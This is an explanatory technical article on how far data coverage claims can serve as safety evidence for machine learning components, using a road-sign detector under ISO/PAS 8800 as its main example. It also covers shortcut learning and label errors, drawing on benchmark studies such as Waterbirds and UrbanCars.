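# Shortcut learning, label errors and the limits of data coverage as safety evidence

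## What does a data coverage claim say, and what is it used to prove?

A data coverage claim is the claim that a dataset contains enough examples of every specified condition, or combination of conditions, in which a system will operate. Developers make such claims about machine learning components in cars, hospitals and aircraft, where a wrong output can injure someone. For ordinary software, an engineer writes down what the program must do in each situation, and a reviewer can check the code against that description. A machine learning model has no such description and instead learns from labelled examples how to map inputs to outputs. The examples therefore serve as a large part of its specification, and any situation missing from them is left unspecified.

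*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) is a fully worked example from the car industry. Richard Hawkins works on safety cases at the University of York, and BSI, the British standards body, published his use case in January 2025. It applies ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, to a road-sign detector, which draws a box round each sign in the video frames from a car's camera and assigns the sign a class.

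Its main safety requirement is that the detector must find a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres of the vehicle. Those figures come from an analysis of the whole car, which covered how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, how many frames the decision software needs before it acts, and how far the car travels while braking on a bad surface. Other requirements limit false detections and restrict errors in a sign's position to at most 1.2 metres.

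A developer cannot yet train a model against these requirements, so Hawkins translates them into a score, mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes. The detector must reach 0.90 across a table of six attributes, which are conditions with fixed sets of values. Rain and fog can each be none, low, medium or high. Glare angle can be none, 0, 30 or 60. Ambient light can be normal, bright or dark, obscuration of the sign can be none, 10% or 50%, and damage to it can be none, minor or severe. The developer must therefore obtain samples that represent "each viable combination" of the six attributes.

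### Counting the conditions

Three of the six attributes have four values each and the other three have three each, for a total of 21 single values. The six attributes form 15 pairs. Three pairs contain two four-valued attributes and give 16 combinations each, nine contain one four-valued and one three-valued attribute and give 12 each, and three contain two three-valued attributes and give 9 each, for a total of 48 + 108 + 27 = 183 pairs of values. Combining all six attributes gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 full combinations, or cells.

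Hawkins defines completeness as the presence of the listed features in the samples for all classes, and his dataset has 43 sign classes. On that reading, there are 1,728 × 43 = 74,304 cells, including the impossible ones. The dataset contains about 52,000 images.

| What the data must contain | Conditions alone | For each of 43 sign classes | Fewest images per class that could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
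| Every single value | 21 | 903 | 4 |
| Every pair of values | 183 | 7,869 | at least 16 |
| Every triple of values | 847 | 36,421 | at least 64 |
| Every full combination | 1,728 | 74,304 | 1,728 |

The rows differ greatly in strength. Four well-chosen photographs of a stop sign cover every value of every attribute, since no attribute has more than four values. A developer could then report that the data include high rain, darkness and severe damage, even if the only high-rain photograph shows a clean sign in normal daylight. Coverage of pairs rules that out, because high rain must then appear with every value of each other attribute, including darkness and severe damage.

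A dataset that covers every pair of values can still miss combinations of three or more. It can hold foggy scenes at night, half-hidden signs at night and half-hidden signs in fog, but no half-hidden sign in fog at night. Hawkins's own example includes almost exactly this case. After talking to domain experts, the team added images of obscured signs in fog and low light to the final verification data, because human drivers or earlier autonomous systems find that combination especially hard. Only coverage of full combinations guarantees that no mixture of the listed values is missing, but it takes many more images, because each image covers 15 pairs and only one full combination.

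Even if each of the 52,000 images fell in a different cell, they would cover only 70% of the 74,304 combinations, and the developer would have to show that the other 30% are impossible. Hawkins sets aside a fifth of the images for internal testing, which leaves roughly 41,600 for development and raises the share that must be impossible to 44%. Stop signs alone have the same problem, because a separate requirement demands equal numbers of samples for every sign, and an equal split gives each class about 1,200 images for its 1,728 cells. These figures are approximate because the team also removed German signs that do not occur on British roads and merged some rare classes. Hawkins does not report how many cells the finished dataset fills, but real images are unevenly distributed across cells because a camera on a public road records whatever weather there is.

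Requiring only one image per cell is also a lenient standard. To be 95% confident that the detector finds the sign in at least 95% of frames within one cell, a tester would need 59 independent images with no misses, since 0.95 must be raised to at least the 59th power to fall below 0.05. For the stop sign's 1,728 cells, that comes to 101,952 images. The safety requirement applies its 95% to all frames together, not to each cell, so this figure is only a point of comparison. It does indicate how many more images it takes to measure performance in a condition than to include that condition in the data.

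Obscuration is a continuous quantity, and someone chose to sample it in the table at none, 10% and 50%. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, ask developers who divide a continuous variable into steps to justify those steps. Their road-sign example uses 43 classes, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which gives 16,856 combinations. They expect some combinations to be missing, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning, and write that completeness is not possible for most practical systems. The developer should find the missing combinations and explain why each gap is harmless.

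That illustration includes light and heavy snow, but the BSI table, which Hawkins describes as simplified, has no snow. A dataset could fill all 1,728 cells of the table without containing any snow, and the coverage claim would still be true, because it applies only to the attributes the table lists.

The BSI team analysed how the features on its list were distributed and found one gap, too few images with high levels of rain, which it filled with synthetic images. It used simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, then checked a random sample of the results for relevance and accuracy. Using synthetic images is ordinary practice, and the alternative is to wait for bad weather near the right signs, but they can introduce misleading patterns of their own.

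### What the claim supports

Coverage figures become safety evidence when a developer includes them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators and standards in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require such cases. A safety case is usually organized as a tree, with a broad claim at the top that is repeatedly divided into narrower ones until each rests on a document or a test result.

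AMLAS, the York method, supplies ready-made pieces of that tree for machine learning. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, and the model's training, verification and deployment. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) set out the current version in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* and apply it to the same road-sign detector. The top claim of the data stage is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. It is supported by two claims, that the requirements placed on the data are adequate and that the data meet them. AMLAS places four criteria under the second claim, each with its own validation results as evidence.

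Relevance is how well the data match the intended environment and equipment. The BSI images came from Germany and from a different camera than the one on the target car, so the developer argues that the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution. Completeness is how fully the data cover the listed conditions, and a data coverage claim is a claim about completeness. Accuracy is how faithfully the recorded data and labels reflect what was there. For the detector, each labelled box must enclose the whole sign even where a branch hides part of it, so the team trained its annotators to do this and checked a random sample of their boxes. Balance is how the samples are divided among classes. The team had too few warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so it merged those signs into one class, and it discarded surplus speed-limit signs.

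Data can be complete without being balanced. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues cite an analysis of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, in which 93.6% of the training data came from men. The data would have passed a check that every value of the attribute "sex" appeared, but the model might well perform worse for women.

On paper, coverage proves rather little within this structure. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. The data must be good enough to make such a model possible, and the later stages must show that the developer has built one. Completeness at the data stage therefore means only that the model had the chance to learn from foggy scenes, for example.

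Coverage is also used at the verification stage, where it matters more. The detector must score 0.90 over the whole range of the six attributes, and a test score is evidence about the whole range only if the test images cover it. Paterson and colleagues write that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems, and that verification data doesn't need to be balanced or complete but should over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble. They say people outside the development team should assemble the data, with the aim of breaking the model. For the BSI detector, the testers concentrated on fog, which is hard for the car's sensors, and added increasing amounts of artificial haze. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the testers' scale.

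So a careful developer can offer more evidence than a table of filled cells. But the haze test varies a condition that was already on the list, and the expert-chosen images combine listed conditions. The developer uses the list to decide what data to collect and most of what to test. Whether good results across such a list justify a claim of safe behaviour on the road depends on what the model has learned from the images and whether their labels are right.

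### What the specification and the law ask of data

Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor European law prescribes the 1,728 cells. ISO (2024), the international standards organisation, published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024, and by mid-2026 its catalogue listed it as due for revision. ISO is preparing a full International Standard to succeed it, but that project is at an early stage, so developers still work from the 2024 text.

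As Hawkins lists them, the ISO specification's requirements on data are mostly requirements on process. The developer must define a life cycle for each dataset, from collection through to maintenance, and identify which properties of the data bear on safety. The developer must also analyse the dataset for insufficiencies, find their causes and work out whether they could lead to a breach of a safety requirement. The data requirements must then include countermeasures for those insufficiencies, and the developer must be able to trace the data requirements to the safety requirements they serve. The list doesn't specify a number of images or a level of coverage. ISO explains in the introduction that applications of AI vary so widely, and the technology changes so fast, that it is not possible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to build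 its own argument, and the developer has to choose between covering single values, pairs and full combinations, and defend that choice.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the data behind high-risk AI systems, comes closer to naming a standard of quality. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant to the system's intended purpose, sufficiently representative for it and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. Providers must identify data gaps that prevent compliance and say how they can address them. The wording resembles the York criteria, but the phrase "to the best extent possible" means that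 a dataset with known errors and gaps can comply if the provider has done what was feasible.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The harmonised standards meant to set out the requirements in technical detail are late. One, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, but the others are still in development, so no harmonised standard yet defines what "complete" means for a dataset.

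For a road-sign detector in a car sold in the EU, Article 10 will not bind the maker directly even in 2028. Section B of the EU's *Annex I* lists product laws that include the type approval of motor vehicles. Under the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in those products, and Article 10 is not one of them. In practice, the carmaker's data argument will have to meet vehicle regulations and satisfy the engineers who review the safety case.

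### Reasons to doubt the argument

Those reviewers look for defeaters, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) defines as any information that calls part of the argument into question. The paper is about misuse of general-purpose AI, but the idea applies equally to cars. Because a developer building a safety case wants to reach a particular conclusion, Barrett and colleagues recommend that other people, some of them from outside the company, look for flaws. The developer then changes the system or the argument in response. Any part of a defeater that this doesn't resolve is a residual doubt, which the developer has to state and someone has to accept.

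Defeaters come in three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. For example, records from a trial fleet might show that the detector misses stop signs in a tenth of the relevant frames, which contradicts the claim that it meets its 95% requirement. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. An auditor might open the images tagged "high rain" and find drizzle in most of them, in which case the coverage table is wrong, however well the detector performs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, without disputing either one. A reviewer might accept that the table is correct and the detector may be safe, but find a reason why a correct table would not show that it is safe.

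When an argument needs all its claims to be true, doubt about one can greatly weaken it. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven independent components, all of them necessary, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each component. AMLAS's data argument likewise needs all four criteria to be met, though no one assumes that accuracy and completeness are fully independent.

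Label errors are a common source of undermining defeaters. A label error is an incorrect annotation, such as a wrong class, a misplaced box or an object left unmarked, as when an annotator overlooks a stop sign behind a branch. Engineers score a model against the recorded labels, which they call the ground truth even though some labels may be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues describe a study of retinal scans by Krause and others in which three specialists first supplied labels by majority vote and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The same model made 30% fewer errors when scored against the labels settled by discussion than against the majority-vote labels.

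A shortcut gives rise to an undercutting defeater. The core feature of an image is the part that makes its label correct, which for a stop sign is the octagonal shape and the word on it. A spurious cue is a part of the input that predicts the label in the training data but need not do so in use, and a shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on such a cue. Suppose that nearly every stop sign in the dataset stands beside a thick white line across the road. A model could learn to report a stop sign largely from the line. None of the six attributes concerns road markings, so the developer could fill every cell of the table with correctly labelled images, and the test images would still show the white line in rain, in fog and in the dark. The car would then miss a stop sign at a junction where the road had been resurfaced and the line not yet repainted.

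## How can a model trained on every listed condition still learn the wrong cue?

Data coverage describes which combinations of conditions occur in a dataset. What a model learns also depends on how often each image feature appears with each label and how easily training can use that feature. A developer can therefore include every listed combination, and even some stop signs without a white line, and still get a detector that relies on the line to identify stop signs.

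*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a small mathematical model for calculating when this happens. Each example has one of two equally common labels, here "stop sign" and "other sign". It also has one core feature and one or more cues, and each of these features points to one of the labels. In the training data, each feature points to the correct label with a fixed probability above one half. Given the label, the features are independent, so a blurred sign is no more likely than a clear one to come with a misleading line. The learner is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and chooses a label by whether the total is above or below zero.

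With unlimited training data, a feature that agrees with the label with probability q contributes the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(q/(1 − q)), to the total. This counts towards the correct label when the feature is right and against it when the feature is wrong. A feature that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, so it contributes ln 19, or about 2.94. The contributions add up because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

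### A worked example

Suppose that the visible shape and lettering of the sign, the core, point to the correct label in 90% of images, because some signs are distant or half hidden. The core then contributes 2.20. The white line agrees with the label in 95% of images and contributes 2.94. In 10,000 images, the combinations occur this often:

| | Line agrees with the label | Line misleads |
|---|---|---|
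| Core agrees with the label | 8,550 | 450 |
| Core misleads | 950 | 50 |

Each number splits evenly between the two labels, so even the smallest of the eight cells holds 25 images. A coverage table that listed white lines as an attribute would show no gaps.

When the core and the line disagree, the line outweighs the core by 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74, so the model's answer always matches the line. It is therefore wrong on all 500 images in which the line is wrong. It still scores 95% on data like the training data, and no model could do better on such data. A model that used only the core would score 90%, so the shortcut model would score higher on an ordinary test with images from the same source. On roads where the line was right only half the time, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

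More images in the same proportions would not help. A million images would include 50,000 with a misleading line, but the weights would stay the same because they depend on the proportion. For the core to dominate, the line's agreement would have to fall below 90%. Adding 556 images with a misleading line to the original 10,000 would achieve this, but only a developer who already suspected the line would know to collect them.

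With several cues, the worst case is an image in which they all mislead. When the core is right, the model classifies every group correctly if and only if the core's contribution exceeds the sum of the cues' contributions. Even weak cues can break this condition, because their contributions add up. Four cues that each agree with the label only 65% of the time contribute 0.62 each, for a total of 2.48, while a core that is right 90% of the time contributes 2.20. When the core is right, the model then fails only if all four cues mislead, as they do in 1.5% of the training images, so a tester who changed one cue at a time would see no errors.

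### Removing one cue can expose another

A developer who discovers a cue can try to break its link with the label, for instance by pasting the signs onto randomly chosen backgrounds. A cue that is right half the time has odds of 1, so it contributes ln 1 = 0.

Alavi gives an example with a core that is right 80% of the time (log-odds of 1.39) and three cues that agree with the label 95%, 88% and 60% of the time (2.94, 1.99 and 0.41). For a stop sign, the cues might be the white line, a junction in the background and a grey post. The table lists the totals for images in which the core is right. A negative total means the model misclassifies the image.

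| Cues that mislead | All three cues active | Line neutralised | Line and junction neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.73 | 3.78 | 1.79 |
| Line | 0.84 | 3.78 | 1.79 |
| Junction | 2.74 | −0.20 | 1.79 |
| Post | 5.92 | 2.97 | 0.98 |
| Line and junction | −3.15 | −0.20 | 1.79 |
| Line and post | 0.03 | 2.97 | 0.98 |
| Junction and post | 1.93 | −1.01 | 0.98 |
| All three | −3.96 | −1.01 | 0.98 |

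With all the cues active, the model gets two of the eight groups wrong. Neutralising the line, the strongest cue, leaves both errors in place and adds two more, in groups where the junction points to the wrong answer and the line had outweighed it. Those two added groups make up about 9% of the training data (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.12). Yet the lowest total in the table rises from −3.96 to −1.01, and neutralising the junction as well makes every total positive. The developer can leave the post alone, because its 0.41 is less than the core's 1.39.

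Alavi proves that this pattern holds in general. Neutralising each cue raises the lowest total, so worst-group accuracy never falls. But a group in which the cue had been right loses the cue's contribution to its total, and the model starts getting that group wrong if the total was no larger than that contribution.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) had already observed the effect in image networks in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which a model must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Most urban cars appear in places such as alleys, next to objects such as fire hydrants, and most country cars appear on forest or field roads, next to cows or horses. The background and the object each match the car's label 95% of the time. Both match in 90.25% of the training images, only one does in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%,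 so every combination is present. Alavi, who rebuilt the dataset with the original generator, used 4,000 training images per class, so the rarest group had about ten images of each class.

An ordinary network scored 97.6% on images mixed in the same proportions as the training data. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. When both were misleading, it was right 28.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

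Li and colleagues then tried group distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates training on whichever labelled group has the highest loss. With labels for the background only, the accuracy drop due to a misleading background shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the drop due to a misleading object grew from 11.3 to 26.9. With labels for the object only, the drop due to a misleading object shrank from 11.0 to 0.5, but the drop due to a misleading background grew from 15.4 to 31.4. In both cases, accuracy where both cues misled rose from about 29% to about 40%, as the linear model predicts.

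That prediction applies only to methods that break the link between a cue and the label. CutMix, a general-purpose technique that pastes patches of one training image into another, nearly tripled the drop caused by a misleading background, to 45.0 points. It also increased the drop when both cues were misleading, to 86.5 points.

The cues in UrbanCars are artificial, but Li and colleagues found a natural one in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many of its pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, a feature that a table of weather, light and obscuration would not include. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%.

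### Where the linear model falls short

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, with a watermark as a second cue. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and neutralising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with neither cue neutralised, and rose to 93.4% with the background neutralised, 85.8% with the watermark neutralised and 98.2% with both neutralised.

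A harder test used pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial cues, each matching the correct label 95% of the time. Using the effects of single misleading cues, the additive rule predicted accuracy almost perfectly for groups with several misleading cues (R² = 0.996). But neutralising a cue also lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in groups where the theory predicts no change. The theory's totals assume that the core feature, here the animal, points to the correct label, but in some of those pictures the animal was hard to make out and the cues had been helping the model classify them.

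The linear model also takes its features as given, whereas a network has to learn them from pixels. In the cat and dog experiment, a network with ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on images like those it was trained on and 0% in the worst group. Retraining the whole network with all four cues neutralised raised accuracy in the worst group to 70.9%, but retraining only the last layer raised it to 19.0%. The original network had not learned a usable representation of the animals, so changing how the last layer weighted its features could help only a little. Real cues are also not independent of each other. Wet roads, reflections and dim light tend to occur together, and adding up their separate contributions would misstate their joint effect.

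A larger omission is that this calculation doesn't explain why trained models use shortcuts even in tasks where the core always gives the right label. As q approaches 1, ln(q/(1 − q)) grows without limit, so such a core would outweigh any cues that were sometimes wrong. Many vision tasks have a core like this, such as the shape and lettering that settle the label of a legible stop sign.

### Why a perfect core is not enough

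*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts with a case where one would expect no trouble. The core is +1 or −1 and always equals the label, while the cue is +B or −B and usually has the same sign as the label. Gradient descent trains the model by changing its weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error. If some set of weights classifies every example correctly, long training moves a linear model toward the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

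The core has weight u and the cue has weight v. Examples in which the cue is right require u + Bv ≥ 1, and examples in which it misleads require u − Bv ≥ 1. Adding the two gives u ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is u = 1 and v = 0, and the model ignores the cue. In this idealised case, a single example in the otherwise empty cell is enough to produce this result, even if it is one in a million. Without that example, the second condition disappears, and the smallest solution gives the cue more weight than the core whenever B is greater than 1.

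Real examples also differ in many irrelevant ways, and a model can use those differences to memorise the exceptions. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number, the core, always predicted the label. Another, the cue, was ten times as large but was right only 90% of the time, so it was misleading in about 100 examples. The other 298 numbers were random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data but scored below 40% on test data in which the cue was right only 10% of the time.

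The maximum-margin solution favours small weights, and a weight of 0.1 on the cue moves the score as far as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The model can therefore classify about 900 examples correctly with only a small weight on the cue. The other 100 each have a nearly unique pattern of noise, so weights matched to those patterns raise their scores a great deal and barely change the rest. The model thus memorises these 100 examples instead of learning from them that the cue is unreliable. New examples with a misleading cue have different noise, and the model classified only about 30% of them correctly.

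Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the cue than on the core feature when the misleading examples are under a tenth of the data, the cue is large enough and there is enough noise to memorise. A model can favour the cue even when it has fewer weights than there are examples. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the problem to two imbalances. A small group is easier to memorise than a large one, and unequal group sizes make gradient descent take longer to remove the model's reliance on the cue. In their simple tasks, models trained on data with neither imbalance did not rely on the cue.

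Besides margins, how common each kind of example is can also affect what a model learns. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. In a simplified case, the trained network gives a cluster's direction a weight of πm/(V + πm²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and V is the average variance within clusters. If the examples within each cluster are identical, V is zero and the weight is 1/m regardless of π, as in the four-point case, where a cluster only has to be present. If the examples vary, the weight depends on the cluster's share. With m and V both equal to 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32 and one with 2.5% gets 0.02. Lim and colleagues also show that the preference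 for the common cluster can persist under training methods that limit margins.

### What training learns first

The order in which a network learns features also matters. In logistic training, an example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + eˢ), where s is its score on the correct side. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when s is zero, and falls to 0.05 at a score of 2.94 and 0.007 at a score of 5. Once an easy cue gives most examples high scores, they add almost nothing to the gradient, so training does little to teach the network other features. Earlier researchers had named this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) derives conditions under which a stronger feature hinders the learning of a weaker one.

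Li and colleagues found that a network trained on UrbanCars learned to rely on the background early. After one pass through the training data, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of a balanced set of images. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that a network trained on coloured handwritten digits similarly learns the colour quickly, and that the shape of the digit becomes dominant only later.

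The training objective also matters. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared ordinary classifiers with generative ones, which learn to model the entire image for each label and so cannot rely on an easy cue alone. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds on land and water backgrounds, the ordinary classifier was right 32.2% of the time in its worst group and the generative one 79.4%, even though both learned from the same images and so had the same coverage.

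LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a small neural network can get stuck on a shortcut. In their task, the label depends on whether two inputs match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither input alone helps predict the label, so the rule is relatively hard to learn. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining inputs are noise.

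In a brief opening phase, the cue's weight in each unit of the network comes to match the sign of that unit's output weight. The cue's influence then grows exponentially until it determines the network's answer. The weights for the core grow too, but from a much smaller initial push. For the rest of training, the cue's influence keeps growing slowly, while the flattened loss limits the growth of the core's weights. As the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong. Without the cue, the same amount of data would be enough to learn XOR.

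The proof holds only if λ shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, so it applies to cells that are nearly empty. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a simplified calculation for a single unit. In a simulation with 100 inputs and λ at 10%, the core stayed suppressed throughout the run, though every batch of 5,000 examples contained about 500 with a misleading cue. At higher values of λ, the network eventually learned XOR but also kept the cue in separate units.

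In the single-unit calculation, where λ is the share of examples with a misleading cue, the cue's contribution first settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 5% this is 2.94, the same as in Alavi's model. The core then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.28 for λ = 5% but only 0.014 for λ = 0.1%, about twenty times slower. A developer who stops training when average accuracy levels off could easily stop before the core has caught up.

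### Many models fit the same data

In the worked example with the white line, the shortcut improved accuracy on the training distribution. Often a shortcut gives no such advantage, and a model that used only the core would score just as well on a held-out test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can return many models with equally good scores on held-out data from the same source. Which model the developer gets may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights.

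D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the altered images. A larger model with far more pretraining data was more accurate throughout, but its scores on low-contrast images still varied about twenty times as much as its scores on ordinary ones.

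The same thing happened with a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions, again different only in their random starting points, performed similarly on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on a fifth type. For two of them, calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) was nearly identical on the four familiar cameras and clearly different on the new one. In language models, the random starting point also affected how far a model relied on stereotypes. Across 100 versions of a model that scores how similar two sentences are, the correlation between the model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in them ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, while the test score stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A stress test is therefore evidence about one trained model, and a developer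 who retrains on the same data from a new random starting point needs a new test.

D'Amour and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to a lack of positivity, a statistical term meaning that some combinations of features rarely or never occur in the data. When the features are listed, this is an ordinary coverage gap that a developer can fill, for example by collecting images from a missing camera type. But the combinations that would distinguish a good rule from a shortcut may involve a feature that nobody has listed.

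Even a complete list of features would not show which one is the core. Alavi shows this with two features that both predict the label. Either can be called the core, and the other the cue, without changing any training examples. On examples where the two features disagree, an answer that is right if one is the core is wrong if the other is, so a model's accuracies under the two choices always add up to 100%. In the worked example, the white line agreed with the label more often than the sign's visible shape did, and only someone who knows what a stop sign is could say which feature should determine the label.

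## What happens when every combination is in the training data, or even balanced?

The standard test case is Waterbirds, in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. They put gulls, pelicans, mallards and other waterbirds onto oceans and lakes 95% of the time and into forests 5% of the time. For landbirds they reversed the proportions. The training set has 4,795 images:

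| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Every combination of bird and background appears in the training data. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on general images and trained it further on these until it classified every one correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so even getting every waterbird on land wrong would lower it by only 1.2 points.

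The perfect training score suggests that the network had memorised the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues made memorising harder, ordinary training did even worse on the rare birds. With a strong penalty on large weights, accuracy in the worst group fell to 21.3%, while the average was still 95.7%. After a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7% and the average was 93.8%. All three networks had the same data coverage, and their averages differed by less than four points.

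Later results for ordinary training are somewhat better. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports 64.9% accuracy in the worst group in its 2025 experiments. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report 74.9%, which still means the model misclassifies about a quarter of the birds in that group.

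Covering the rare combinations helps. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 images of birds on the "wrong" background, 5% of the training set, accuracy in the worst group fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. They also made a harder test from synthetic pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings. The training set included every vehicle type and every setting, but it showed each type in only two settings, and the test used the other pairings. An ordinary classifier scored 37.9% overall and 9.5% in its worst group. So a dataset can include every vehicle type and every setting and still leave a model with very low accuracy on the missing pairs.

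Large pretrained models can have the same weakness without any training on the benchmark. CLIP, a general model that matches images to text, had 31.5% accuracy on its worst Waterbirds group. Qwen3-VL, a newer vision-language model, reached 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background, and did much worse without that instruction. On a similar test with dog breeds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was between 79.6% and 92.4%, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

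### Which images fill the cells

The number of images also matters, even when group proportions stay roughly the same. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on random subsets of Waterbirds. As the subsets shrank, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Across ten datasets, they found that choosing a subset with a weaker link between cue and label did not reliably produce a more robust model.

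In *Mind the Tail* (2026), the choice of images within each group could cancel the whole benefit of a better mix of groups. On subsets of Waterbirds, random selection led to a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Changing the mix of groups to match a more varied selection, in which 18.8% of birds were on the "wrong" background, raised it to 63.7%. Filling those same group quotas with difficult images gave 52.2%, while easy images gave 64.0%, although a table of group counts would be identical in both cases.

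### Eight images in the rare groups

Developers in medicine and other safety-related fields often have far fewer images than Waterbirds provides. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) recreated that situation with five datasets. Four of them had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the first version, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images in each class, which left two rare groups. In the second, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images in one class and was evenly split in the other, which left one rare group. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images.

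The fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, had a natural shortcut in follicle size. A follicle's stage of growth depends on its layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. The dataset's smallest group had 93 training images.

The last column of the table gives the result of retraining only the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from every group.

| Task | Cue | Rare groups | Validation accuracy | Worst group on test | Worst group after balanced retraining |
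|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 2 | 97.5% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| | | 1 | 92.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |
| Smiling | Watermark | 2 | 94.0% | 7.3% | 34.1% |
| | | 1 | 77.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 2 | 92.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% |
| | | 1 | 89.0% | 40.6% | 41.8% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 2 | 99.0% | 9.2% | 23.0% |
| | | 1 | 88.5% | 42.1% | 60.5% |
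| Follicle stage | Follicle size | Natural imbalance | 89.3% | 48.1% | 70.8% |

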